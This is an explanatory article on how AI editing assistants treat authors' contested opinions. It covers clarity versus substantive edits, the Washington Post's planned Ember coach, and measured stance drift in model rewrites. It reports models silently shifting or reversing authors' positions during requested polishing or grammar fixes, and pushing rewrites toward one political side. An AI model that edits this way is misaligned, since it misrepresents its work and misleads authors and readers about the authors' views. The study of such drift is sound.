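# How AI Editing Assistants Should Treat an Author's Contested Opinions

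## Opinion writing with an AI editor

An AI editing assistant is a program that corrects, rewrites, extends or criticises an author's writing. Spelling and grammar checkers have done a little of this for decades. Current assistants run on a large language model (a "model" for short), a kind of AI trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. This training allows it to read a draft on almost any subject and write new prose about it. Authors use these assistants through a chat window or a side panel in the word processor.

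Much of what people ask AI assistants to do is editing. Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that writing accounted for about 40 per cent of work-related messages to ChatGPT in June 2025, and that about two thirds of all writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied. Opinion writers use AI too. Russell, Karpinska, Akinode and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* through a commercial detector and found that they were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles in the same papers. Such detectors look for text a model wrote, so they miss cases where an author asks a chatbot for objections and then reworks the paragraph by hand. The share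 of columns written with some AI help is therefore probably larger than any such count.

An opinion piece argues for a position on a matter of public interest. Here is an invented paragraph from one, by a resident who wants free buses:

> Our city should scrap bus fares. Fares bring in less then a tenth of what the buses cost to run, and collecting them delays the bus at every stop. People who cant afford a car have to pay the fares and lose the time. The council says it needs the revenue, but last year it found the money for a new car park.

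A question is contested when informed people still disagree about it, because the evidence is open or because they weigh values differently. Whether to scrap the fares is contested for both reasons. It is hard to predict how many drivers would switch to a free bus, and people differ over whether passengers or taxpayers should pay for one. But the council's accounts settle whether the "tenth" is correct, so an assistant that pointed out an error in that figure would not be taking a side on free buses.

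The *stance* of a text is the position it takes on a proposition (for, against or neutral) and how strongly it takes it. The paragraph above supports free buses without qualification. An *attitude* is what the author personally believes, which researchers measure with a survey rather than infer from the text. An author's attitude can differ from the text's stance. For example, our resident may privately favour a one-year trial but have written "scrap" because it makes a better opening.

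### Five kinds of help

An assistant can do five things with this paragraph. Four of them can be roughly ranked by how much the assistant adds to what the author wrote. The fifth, criticism, is not ranked because it need not add any text.

The smallest intervention is correcting errors, such as changing "less then" to "less than" or "cant" to "can't". The author can check both changes at a glance, and neither changes the opinion.

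Rewriting goes further. The author pastes in the paragraph, asks for a clearer version and gets something like this:

> The city should abolish bus fares. They cover less than a tenth of running costs, and collecting them delays the bus at every stop. Residents who cannot afford a car bear both the fares and the delays. The council says it needs the revenue, but last year it paid for a new car park.

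The edit changed every sentence but kept the author's position, although replacing "our city" with "the city" makes the author sound a little less like a resident. A slightly different edit, such as "The city should consider abolishing bus fares," would have read just as smoothly but committed the author to much less.

With sentence completion, the assistant supplies content as well as wording. The author types "The council says it needs the revenue, but", intending to bring up the car park, and pauses. The assistant suggests "a gradual reduction in fares would ease the pressure on its budget", which the author can accept with one keystroke. The suggestion is grammatical and reasonable, but it argues for a different policy. It also appears before the author has finished working out what to say, which is one reason researchers have tested whether such suggestions change beliefs as well as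 texts.

Drafting from notes leaves the machine to write nearly everything. Suppose the author has only a few jottings: free buses, fares under a tenth of costs, slow boarding, worst for the poor, council found money for car park. A model might turn them into this:

> Thousands of residents depend on the bus, yet our city still charges fares that raise less than a tenth of what the service costs. Passengers queue at the ticket reader before every journey, and the burden falls hardest on the poorest. If the council can pay for a car park, it can pay for free buses. It should start with a one-year trial.

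The trial and the "thousands of residents" are not in the notes. Columns about buses often include such details, so they don't stand out, and an author in a hurry could easily approve them. An author who wants only a trial might even be pleased, but the piece's stance would still have come from the model and matched the author's by chance.

An assistant that criticizes the paragraph comments on it without changing it. A competent critic would point out that a car park is a single expense while the lost fares would recur every year, so having paid for a car park does not show that the council could afford to lose the fares. It might add that the paragraph omits the amount the council would have to replace. The author can answer these objections, remove the reference to the car park, or ignore the criticism.

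Experience suggests that the amount of machine-written text is too simple a measure of how risky these kinds of help are. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, wrote there in August 2026 about trying a five-tier scale meant to replace the question of whether someone "used AI". It put him in tier one, for automation, which he found technically accurate but almost useless as a description of what he does. As he first explained in 2024, he writes his articles himself, then asks Lex, an editing tool he has trained on his own style, how it would improve them. He rewrites in response to the good advice and skips the bad. The words in a rewritten passage are all his, but the passage would have been different without the machine. Criticism can therefore change an argument more than a complete rewrite does, and it leaves less of a trace.

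### Why an opinion piece is not an email

People use the same assistants for emails, reports and job applications, where a shift in emphasis usually does little harm. An email is written to get something done. If an assistant changes "I can't do Thursday" to "Thursday is a little difficult for me", the sender sounds meeker, but the meeting still gets moved, and a confused recipient can ask what the sender meant.

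Editors commission opinion pieces for the position they take, and readers come for the same reason. An author who meant "scrap the fares" but publishes "consider scrapping the fares" has delivered a different article, even if every sentence is better than before. Most readers are strangers who cannot write back. They have only the text and will take it as the named author's view. Opponents may quote it against the author years later.

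A dispute at the *Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2026 showed how much the byline matters. The paper's opinion page had run an AI-written op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Columbia Journalism Review criticized the page for embracing it in *Slippery Slop* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, reported that the *Journal* stood by the practice and let its opinion authors use AI without disclosing it. Pachal (2026), in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, argues that the episode was a fight about credibility that no detection software could have prevented, because readers judge AI prose on sight. Pachal admits to having spent a year and a half deleting em-dashes from his own copy, since chatbots overuse them and a reader might wrongly conclude that AI wrote it.

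That quarrel was about machine-written prose under a human name. Whether the prose still says what its author thinks is a separate question. Readers can't judge that, because a missing "must" doesn't show on the page the way stylistic habits do.

### Ember, the *Washington Post*'s planned coach

The *Washington Post* planned to use an assistant of this kind in its own publishing. In June 2025 Ben Mullin of the *New York Times* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the *Post* was preparing a programme known internally as Ripple. It would carry opinion articles from other newspapers, Substack writers and eventually "nonprofessional writers" on the *Post*'s website and app, outside the paywall and separate from its opinion section. Executives put the potential audience at 38 million American adults and expected some of them to submit columns, according to passages from the report quoted in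 *The Washington Post's Plan to Become Forbes, or HuffPo, or Substack* (Siegler, 2025). The nonprofessional writers would get help from Ember, an AI writing coach that the *Post* might begin testing that autumn.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Planning to Bring in ‘Nonprofessional Writers’* has the fullest summary of what Ember would do. Early mock-ups had a "story strength" tracker to show writers how their piece was progressing, and a sidebar that listed "early thesis", "supporting points" and "memorable ending" as the basic parts of a column. A live assistant would ask developmental questions, the kind an editor asks to get an author to think an argument through, and would invite the author to add "solid supporting points". Human editors would review each piece before publication.

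On this description, Ember mostly critiques drafts. None of its reported features writes a sentence of the column, although Futurism, in a hostile account, thought the resulting columns would be AI-generated in all but name. The features could still be harmful or unhelpful. For example, the paragraph on bus fares has an early thesis, several supporting points and a fairly memorable ending, so a tracker that looked only at structure would score it highly and miss the faulty comparison with the car park. The tracker would give the same score to an equally well-built paragraph defending fares. Structure is easy to judge evenly because judging it requires no view on bus fares.

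The word "solid" changes that, because a coach needs some standard of good evidence to tell an author that a supporting point is not solid, and the two sides of a contested question may not share one. If the coach flags one side's points more readily than the other's, authors who want a higher score will adjust their writing, perhaps without noticing in which direction. The reports do not explain how the tracker would have calculated its score. Even the "early thesis" is less neutral than it looks, because an author undecided about free buses would feel some pressure to pick a side by the second sentence.

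The final human review would have been a weak safeguard here. An editor at the end of the process can catch a false figure or a libel, but not reliably. According to Futurism, the technology site CNET promised that editors were reviewing its AI-generated articles, but it still published errors and plagiarism. A change to the author's position is harder to catch than an error, because the editor can't compare the finished column with the author's first draft unless both are provided.

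Critics at the time mostly worried about quality. Amanda Katz (2025), in *Will The Washington Post Embrace the AI Slush Pile?*, expected generic and unoriginal columns. Siegler raised the more pointed question of whether Ripple would take contributions only from people who shared the house view. Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Post*, had announced a few months earlier that its opinion section would write only in defence of "personal liberties and free markets". No report described Ember as favouring a side, but a publisher that has a declared line and also supplies the coach could easily favour one, and an amateur working alone with the software would find it difficult to tell.

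As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report that Ember launched or was formally cancelled. The partnerships started slowly. The publisher of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* turned the idea down, and a co-founder of Substack confirmed talks but no formal agreement in The Guardian's *Washington Post in talks with Substack about using its writers*. In December 2025, Semafor's *‘Iterate through’*, an article about the *Post*'s error-ridden new AI podcast, still listed Ember as a coming product, now for readers who wanted to submit columns to a new opinion app. By then the paper was in serious trouble. Farhi (2026), in *How Will Lewis Lost the Washington Post*, describes how a separate unit for experiments and new products collapsed by October 2025, how the *Post* laid off more than 350 journalists in February 2026, and how its publisher, Will Lewis, left within days. Farhi's long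 account mentions neither Ripple nor Ember. A.J. Katz (2026), in *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year*, reported that O'Neal had announced plans to leave at the end of August 2026.

### Two open questions

Anyone who builds or uses an assistant for opinion writing faces two questions, and Ember would have needed answers to them whether or not it launched. One is when editing for clarity becomes viewpoint steering. Viewpoint steering is help that moves texts or authors towards one side of a contested question without the author having asked for it, even if nobody intended it. It is clear that replacing "less then" isn't steering and that slipping in a one-year trial could be. Most edits fall between these, and authors who accept them usually want them.

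The other question is how to criticise fairly. The resident's paragraph compares a one-off expense with a yearly one. A defender of fares would make the same mistake by comparing the one-off price of new buses with a year's fare income, and it seems reasonable to expect an assistant to flag both. It is much less clear what the assistant should do if one side's drafts contain more such mistakes. It could flag them all and look partisan, or flag the same number on each side and let some bad arguments through.

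## Telling a clearer sentence from a changed position

Distinguishing clarity edits from steering requires checking each edit separately, because a rewritten paragraph may contain ten harmless changes and one that alters the author's position. A *clarity edit* makes a passage easier to understand without changing what the author claims, how strongly, about whom or for what reasons. A *substantive edit* changes at least one of these.

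Scholars of revision have used a similar distinction for more than forty years but still disagree about how to apply it. In *Making Revisions Understandable*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) survey the schemes that followed Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte's 1981 study of meaning-preserving and meaning-changing revisions. In the scheme they present as typical, simplifying a text counts as changing its meaning. *Re3* (2024), a scheme for revisions of scientific papers, instead puts more concise wording under "clarity", along with edits that "amplify meaning". It also groups modality, the grammar of words such as "will" and "may", with spelling and punctuation. Lan and colleagues give "copy-editing" as an example of an overly broad category, so an author who asks an assistant for a copy-edit has said little about which changes are acceptable.

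### The parts an edit can touch

An imaginary columnist writes, "Raising the minimum wage will kill small-town jobs." The claim is that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs in small towns. Its strength comes from "will", which makes it a flat prediction. Its scope is limited to small towns, but the number of jobs is left open. The sentence gives no reasons, so any reasons in an edited version would be new. The blame falls on the policy and, by implication, its supporters. "Kill" is a loaded term, a word that carries a judgement along with its meaning. The tone is blunt and a little angry.

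A statement of opinion has seven parts: claim, strength, scope, reasons, credit or blame, loaded terms and tone. An edit is a clarity edit if it leaves the first five unchanged and a reader would infer the same stance from the new version. Loaded terms and tone can shift a little, because almost any rewording affects them, but not enough to change the stance a reader would infer. Any other edit is substantive, and the editor must ask the author about it.

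Some evidence suggests that people judge edits more consistently in small pieces. For *ArgRewrite V.2*, Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) had 86 people, mostly students, write an op-ed-style essay about self-driving cars and revise it twice. Three trained annotators then labelled each revision as "surface" (wording, grammar or order) or "content". In a pilot on five essays, their agreement was 0.71 on whole sentences and 0.92 on separate phrases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A revised sentence often mixes changes with different purposes, which makes a single label hard to choose.

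The annotators also counted some very small changes as content, such as adding "mainland" before "China", because it narrows the claim. But when a writer changed "rather antisocial" to "somewhat antisocial", they labeled it word usage, although by the test above it is a change of strength. High agreement means that the annotators applied the same rules, and those rules were fairly lenient about hedges.

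The condition about the reader is less reliable. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, showed 129 people pairs of texts, each an original and a model's rewrite, and asked which expressed more certainty. Agreement was only about 0.25 on a similar scale. One person's impression is therefore weak evidence that an edit has preserved the author's stance. An editor in doubt can ask the author, or have several people who have not seen the original say what the author thinks and how firmly.

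### The minimum-wage sentence, edited eight ways

Suppose the author's draft ended in "small town job's", and an editor went on to try seven other changes to the corrected sentence.

| Edit | Result | What changed | Ask the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar fix | Raising the minimum wage will kill small-town jobs. | Nothing | No |
| Milder verb | Raising the minimum wage will reduce small-town jobs. | Loaded term, tone and, slightly, the claim | Yes |
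| "Could" for "will" | Raising the minimum wage could kill small-town jobs. | Strength | Yes |
| "Some" before "jobs" | Raising the minimum wage will kill some small-town jobs. | Scope | Yes |
| Added counterpoint | Although it would lift many workers' pay, raising the minimum wage will kill small-town jobs. | Claim (a second one) | Yes |
| Plain split | Consider what raising the minimum wage will do. It will kill small-town jobs. | Tone, barely | No |
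| Split with a link | Raising the minimum wage squeezes small employers. That will kill small-town jobs. | Reasons | Yes |
| New subject | If the minimum wage rises, employers will kill small-town jobs. | Blame | Yes |

Adding a hyphen to "small town jobs" narrows its meaning, since the phrase could in theory refer to small jobs in a town. No reader would take it that way, so the editor can add the hyphen without asking the author.

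Replacing "kill" with "reduce" in a sentence about jobs changes the claim as well as the tone. To kill a job is to end one that exists, while the number of jobs can also fall because firms hire more slowly. An economist who expected slower hiring and no dismissals would accept the new sentence and reject the old one. "Eliminate" would be closer, because it keeps the claim and loses most of the anger. Whether that edit is acceptable depends on how much of the author's stance the anger expressed, which is a reason to offer it as a suggestion.

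Changing "will" to "could" distorts the author's position more than any other edit of its size. Events can prove the author's prediction wrong, but hardly anything could disprove the new sentence, and many supporters of a higher minimum wage would agree with it. An editor who thinks "will" goes beyond the evidence may be right, but should say so in a comment rather than change the word.

Adding "some" to "will kill jobs" is harder to object to, because the author never wrote "all", and the original might logically be true if only a few jobs disappeared. But readers hear a general pattern in the original and a concession in the edited version.

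The counterpoint leaves every word of the original in place, so an author checking for altered words would find none. But the author now concedes, under their own name, that the policy has a benefit. The concession may make the column more persuasive, and an editor can recommend it in the margin.

Long sentences often need splitting, but an editor can introduce a reason the author never gave when connecting the two halves. Here the added reason is the squeeze on small employers. The author may have had another in mind, such as chain stores replacing staff with machines.

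The edit makes employers the subject, following the common style advice to make people the subjects of verbs. Employers do the dismissing in both versions, but the edit shifts the blame from the policy to the employers.

A single edit can change several parts of a claim. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models essays collected by Kashefi and colleagues. One student had written that, since the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When asked to revise the grammar, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps", which made the claim stronger, and added a condition, that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It also reversed the student's reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is an argument for the cars. The revision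 has no grammatical errors, so an author who checks only for errors would approve it.

### When human editors change, ask or leave alone

Copyeditors have long had to decide which changes they can make without asking the author. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Einsohn and Schwartz (2019), in *The Copyeditor's Handbook*, for the professional norm of small, targeted edits that keep the author's voice. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024) instructs editors working on clarity to "change only what is required" and to preserve the intended meaning. When editors can't tell what an author meant, they write a query, which is a question to the author in the margin. Romantic Circles' *Guide to Author Comments & Queries* tells its scholarly editors to make a fix if it is clear and simple, and to leave a comment, usually just "OK?", if there is any doubt about the meaning.

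David Shipley, then editor of the *New York Times* Op-Ed page, described how his editors worked in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Editing* (2005). They corrected grammar, applied house style, cut articles to length and checked facts. They also suggested transitions, cuts and plainer wording, usually highlighted so that the author could find them. They did not change an author's point of view, so an author who wanted to abolish New York's street fairs would get help making the best case for it. Every change was a suggestion, and nothing ran until the author had approved it.

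That system had failed a few weeks earlier. Phillip Carter, an Army Reserve officer, had written an op-ed urging the president to address a shortage of military recruits. After learning that Carter was returning to active duty, a *Times* editor added lines in which Carter expressed surprise at his orders and at "a surprise tour of Iraq", according to Fox News' *Editorial Judgment?* (2017). Carter rejected the wording twice because it was inaccurate and contrary to his intentions, according to Indiana Daily Student's *changing opinions* (2005). The editor relented, but the paper printed the lines through what it called a production error. Readers complained that a request to the president had become an attack on his administration.

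The added lines did not change the argument about recruitment, but they expressed a feeling the author had not, and readers inferred a different stance from it. The condition about the reader is meant to catch such changes. The editor had asked Carter and he had answered, but the version he approved was not kept track of. An author who pastes text between a chat window and a document can make the same mistake.

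Software can produce forty queries as easily as four, but the author still has to read them all. Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Amy Einsohn and the Making of The Copyeditor's Handbook* reports that when Einsohn, the handbook's original author, had her own book copyedited, the queries took an awful lot of her time and often mattered little in the end. She also saw how easily an editor misreads an author. ACES's *author queries for the nonfiction editor* warns editors not to "weaponize" queries over endlessly debatable points of grammar, and Editors Canada expects editors to settle as much as they can without consultation.

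### Sentences with two meanings

Some sentences can't be made clearer without choosing between two meanings. Suppose the wage column says, "We shouldn't raise the minimum wage because the unions demand it." The author may oppose the increase, partly because the unions demand it. Or the author may think a union demand isn't a good enough reason to raise the wage, but be open to better ones. A comma after "wage" would give the sentence the first meaning. If an assistant added it as a routine punctuation fix, the column could say that an undecided author opposes the increase.

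The Editors Canada standards list resolving ambiguity as a clarity editing task and give a misplaced modifier as the example. An editor can do this when the context leaves one sensible reading. If the next sentence of the column is "Raise it because families can't pay the rent", the editor can safely write "The unions' demand is no reason to raise the minimum wage." Without such a clue, the editor would be guessing. *The questions an editor asks while editing*, from the commercial editing service EditFast, warns that the guess is invisible once made and that the author "accepts a meaning they never chose".

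A good query lists the possible readings and lets the author choose. The Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP, 2024) prints a sample query that does this for a doubtful citation. Shipley's editors sometimes guessed the meaning from what they knew of the author, then proposed more precise wording. This was acceptable because the author would see the highlighted change and have time to object. An assistant that returns a rewritten paragraph without marking the changes removes both protections.

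### Words with no neutral synonym

In disputes over abortion, one side writes "unborn child" and the other "fetus". In disputes over immigration, "illegal immigrant" emphasizes the breach of law, while "undocumented immigrant" reduces it to missing papers. An editor won't find a neutral word that both sides accept as plain description. "Fetus" is the medical term, but using it in a column against abortion concedes part of the argument, since much of what the author wants to establish is that what it names is a child. Swapping such terms changes the stance a reader infers, even though the grammar and the formal claim stay the same. The author's word should therefore stay unless the author agrees to change it.

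Professional codes also ask editors to watch for language that may harm or exclude people, but their guidance on whether to change it is inconsistent. Editors Canada tells stylistic editors to point out such wording, suggest alternatives and understand the author's intentions. Elsewhere, the same standards also let editors remove or amend biased material. EditFast's *What the standard actually asks for* is stricter and says the editor should identify the wording and suggest alternatives, not rewrite it silently or ignore it. This is the better rule for opinion writing. If an assistant's list of harmful terms contains more of one side's vocabulary than the other's, automatic replacement will change that side's columns more. Queries based on the same list would be just as lopsided, but the author could see them and refuse the changes. The Institute of Professional Editors, in IPEd (2024), puts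 clarity, voice and tone, and inclusive language under separate headings, which at least discourages editors from altering voice and tone or making language more inclusive in the name of clarity.

Making terms consistent can cause the same trouble. Plain-language guidance, including Editors Canada's, recommends one word for one meaning. An author might write "unborn child" when speaking for themselves and "fetus" when describing a statute, and an editor following this advice would make the two match. *A Writer’s Guide to Understanding the Copyeditor*, from the science-fiction writers' association SFWA, observes that authors assume a copyeditor can tell a mistake from something intentional. That assumption is risky with loaded terms, so an editor who finds a mixture of them should ask the author about it.

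### Hedges and anger

Style guides treat many hedges as clutter. Editors Canada advises deleting "unnecessary modifiers" and replacing negative constructions with affirmative ones. This is usually good advice, but either edit can change an author's position. Deleting "perhaps" can make a tentative claim sound certain, and changing "It is not certain to fail" to "It may succeed" makes the claim more hopeful.

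People who are responsible for what they sign often want more hedges. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions clinicians approved. Among 62,811 passages that clinicians had replaced, 4,803 had no hedge before the edit and gained one, while 3,135 lost all their hedges. The counts don't show why clinicians made these changes, and most of the passages had no hedge before or after, but the clinicians were clearly not treating hedges as padding.

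Some hedges are redundant. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from computer-science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the qualifications the models had added against the full papers. Both judged 36 of them redundant, often because the original was already cautious enough, and both judged 16 warranted. But redundant hedges may still affect readers. Four readers rated authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5 when one model, GPT-6-astra, had revised the text in this way, and at 4.4 when it had only polished it. This is weak evidence, because there were only four readers and the rewrites differed in other ways too. But it suggests that an editor can't assume that deleting or inserting a hedge is harmless just because the hedge adds no information.

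A workable rule is to cut a hedge without asking only when another hedge expresses the same doubt, as in "may possibly". "In my opinion" is nearly as safe to cut from a signed column. "I suspect" is not, because without it readers wouldn't know that the author has less than full confidence. Even after a careful cut, readers may take the clearer prose for a more extreme opinion.

Softening an angry sentence can also change the author's position. "The council has betrayed every family on this estate" shows how serious the author thinks the matter is and who is responsible. Changing it to "Residents have concerns about the council's decision" makes the grievance milder and removes almost all the blame. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full*, which sets out the UK press code, treats the freedom to be partisan, to challenge and to shock as part of free expression. An editor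 should query an accusation that might be defamatory, and may warn the author that insults will lose the readers the column is meant to win, but neither concern justifies toning down the prose unasked.

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to rewrite the inappropriate parts of arguments. One of its checks is whether the edited sentence is at least as fluent as the original, meaning grammatical, natural, easy to read and clear. The sentence about residents' concerns would pass easily.

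### False facts inside an opinion

Suppose the wage column also says that a neighbouring county lost a third of its jobs after its last increase, but official figures put the loss at 3 per cent. Correcting the figure changes one of the column's reasons, so the edit is substantive and the editor must ask the author. But the author's preference alone does not decide whether the figure stays, because Editors Canada requires editors to make sure that content is not misleading or false. *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* states that the newspaper will not publish a fact it can't verify, and that broader assertions, such as calling a country one of the world's most corrupt, may need qualifying.

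Shipley gives an example of how to do this without taking over the argument. A writer criticizes the police in "Town X" for aggressive new tactics and says they had no reason to change their approach, although news reports show violence rising. The writer can still argue that there are better ways to deal with crime, but can't claim that the police had no reason to change. The editor and writer then look for wording that fits the facts and keeps the argument.

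An assistant can point out the discrepancy, name the source and suggest a repair. It should not correct the figure silently, because the author needs to know that it no longer supports the argument. At 3 per cent, the author may want to drop the county or rethink the column. Keeping factual corrections separate from style edits also makes the author less likely to approve a new number without noticing it. When the *Times* edited an op-ed by Senator Tom Cotton in 2020, the first two rounds dealt with clarity and style and the last with factual accuracy, Cotton's staff told National Review (2020).

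"Will kill small-town jobs" is a forecast on which economists disagree, not a factual error that an official record can correct. People also disagree about when a question stops being contested.

### The objection that style is content

Many writers would reject the attempt to separate clarity edits from changes of position. *The Tighter Weave* (Eha, 2025) describes the biographer Robert Caro yelling down the telephone because full stops had become semicolons and semicolons had become commas. His anger is easy to defend. A semicolon suggests a connection between two facts that a full stop would present separately, and in an argument that connection may be the point. Few words have exact synonyms, and a columnist persuades partly by sounding like a particular person, someone who says "our city" and "kill". On this view, every edit changes the content a little, and editors call something a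 clarity edit only when they haven't noticed how it changes the content.

Much of this is true, and the evidence above supports it. Trained annotators labeled a changed hedge as a word-usage edit, and a few added words about surprise altered what readers thought Carter was saying. But an editor needs a rule for when to ask the author, not a class of edits that change nothing, and such a rule can be useful even if it is partly a convention. Nearly every author would want to be asked about a change involving "could", but hardly any would want to be asked about "job's" and "jobs", even though that choice may also affect what readers learn about the author.

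The objection does show that the threshold for querying an edit can't be the same for everyone. Caro would want to hear about changes to semicolons, while a first-time contributor might be glad never to think about them. Authors should be able to set the threshold, and even edits that need no query should stay visible so that authors can undo them.

The reply works less well for a complete rewrite. A rewritten paragraph may contain thirty changes, too many to ask about separately, and the author will probably judge it as a whole. Editors Canada's instruction to change only what is required is more important here than skill in writing queries, because an assistant that makes only four changes can ask about the two that matter.

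## How AI rewriting moves the position in a text

An author who judges a rewritten paragraph as a whole may not notice that several changes shift its stance in the same direction. Researchers have begun to measure the combined effect of such changes by looking for *stance drift*, any difference between the stance an author meant and the stance of the text after AI help.

Drift can take several forms. Suppose one resident writes a column arguing for free buses and another writes one arguing against them. A reader scores each draft from 0 (firmly against free buses) to 1 (firmly in favour), and gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.2. An assistant then rewrites both.

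| What the assistant does | Column for free buses | Column against | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both positions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Makes both firmer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Makes both milder | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Moves both towards free buses | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

Only the last row shows *directional bias*, which is drift that is, on average, towards the same side whichever side the author took. In the two rows above it, the assistant also changed what both residents said, but the average doesn't show this. Studies published in 2026 have reported all three kinds of drift, sometimes in wording that suggests AI editing has one typical effect.

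### Posts that came back more in favour

LinkedIn offered a button that improved a user's post until 2026. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imitated this kind of feature with nine models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, one Ministral 3 model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-5.6-luna. The models improved tweets on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. They also turned single-sentence arguments from the web into posts on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Abortion appeared in both sets, so there were 13 topics in all. The models had a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning", and were asked to improve a tweet, polish it or make it more engaging.

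To score the posts, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human texts labelled "in favour" and those labelled "against". Each new post got a score between 0 and 1 depending on which average it resembled more. The score combined five classifiers of this kind, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. Together they classified about 87 per cent of the human tweets correctly, but only 82 per cent of those about feminism.

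The bias of a single edit is β = y − x, where x is the original's score and y is the rewrite's score. One tweet tagged #feminist joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" and scored 0.704. A Llama model's rewrite, which describes the tweet's author as "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, so β was 0.261.

Each tweet went through fifteen rewrites, five for each of three requests, and fifteen versions of one tweet are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for such repetition. In simplified form it is

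β = a + b × (side the author took) + (offset for this text) + (offset for this request) + noise

The offsets account for differences between individual tweets and requests, and a is the average shift on the topic. The sample for each topic contained equal numbers of tweets for and against, so an assistant that made both sides equally firm or equally mild would have an a of about zero. The main analysis left out any rewrite that moved a tweet across 0.5, because an author would be unlikely to post an opinion they don't hold.

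For gemma-3-12b, the average push was statistically distinguishable from zero on all six tweet topics, towards "in favour" on five and towards "against" on atheism. Results were broadly similar for the other models and the drafting task, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias. In a plain-language summary of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that the models also pushed against the death penalty.

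The same lopsidedness is clearer in the rewrites that changed sides. The table gives the percentage of texts that started on one side and ended on the other, for gemma-3-12b and gpt-5.6-luna, the study's only proprietary model.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
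| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Some of these changes do reverse the author's position. A Llama model rewrote a tweet that cheered a woman on with "We all know #AbortionIsMurder" and tagged it #ProChoice. Another tweet sarcastically called reports of ice cracking in summer "SO ALARMING" and added #climatechangehoax. Ministral treated the alarm as sincere and ended its version with #ClimateAction. If one side of a dispute uses more sarcasm, an editor that misses sarcasm will shift texts towards the other side, even if it has no other bias.

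Other reversals may be measurement errors. The classifiers were trained on human texts, and a polished post may resemble one side's texts more closely even when its argument hasn't changed. The score also measures how clearly a post resembles one side, which is not quite the same as how strongly its author feels. A joke about being asked so often to become a vicar that "it might actually happen" scored 0.231 on atheism. The rewrite included a request for prayers and scored 0.061, although neither version contains an argument about whether God exists.

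As a check, the researchers told gemma-3-12b to support conservative or liberal views while it edited, and the bias moved in the expected directions. This shows that the score responds to political slant, but not that a faithful edit would score exactly zero. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with human participants. Until someone does, the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

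### A political lean or a cheerful one

The edits push texts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, gun control and climate change, and against the death penalty, which looks like the politics of the American left. The researchers also asked each model to write a statement on each topic and scored it the same way. Across models and topics, the opinion in the statement correlated with the bias in the edits at r = 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in bias. When the researchers told gemma-3-12b to support conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed.

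A simpler possible explanation is that asking for a more engaging post tends to produce a warmer one, and a warm post about something usually counts as being in favour of it. This would explain why gemma-3-12b moved tweets towards favouring both Clinton and Trump, who were rivals for the presidency when people wrote the tweets. It also fits the shift towards nuclear energy, which is not generally a left-wing cause.

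A preference for warm language may even explain why the models' edits pushed against atheism when their own statements favoured it. The atheist tweets printed in the study are mostly jibes, while the tweets on the other side are largely devotional. One sceptic asked how the crucifixion could have led to salvation when all it started was the Dark Ages. Ministral rewrote this as an invitation to discover how the event became "the cornerstone of hope for billions". An editor that replaces mockery with uplifting language will make such posts more religious, even if its own statements favour atheism.

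Warmth explains only part of the bias. If the models simply affirmed the topic, they would have produced more support for the death penalty, but all nine changed support into opposition far more often than the reverse. Warmth also doesn't explain why gemma-3-12b changed criticism of Clinton into support about sixteen times as often as the reverse, while its reversals on Trump were almost even. The most plausible reading is that the bias is partly a matter of tone and partly political, but this design can't show how much each contributes. An experiment with warm posts against abortion and angry posts in favour of it would help, because tone and politics would then push the rewrites in opposite directions.

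The cause of the shift matters little to an author in practice. A columnist against gun control whose column comes back friendlier and less definite has lost part of the argument either way. The cause does matter a good deal to a developer, because making a model's stated opinions more balanced would not correct a bias that comes from tone.

### The same essays, revised by people and by models

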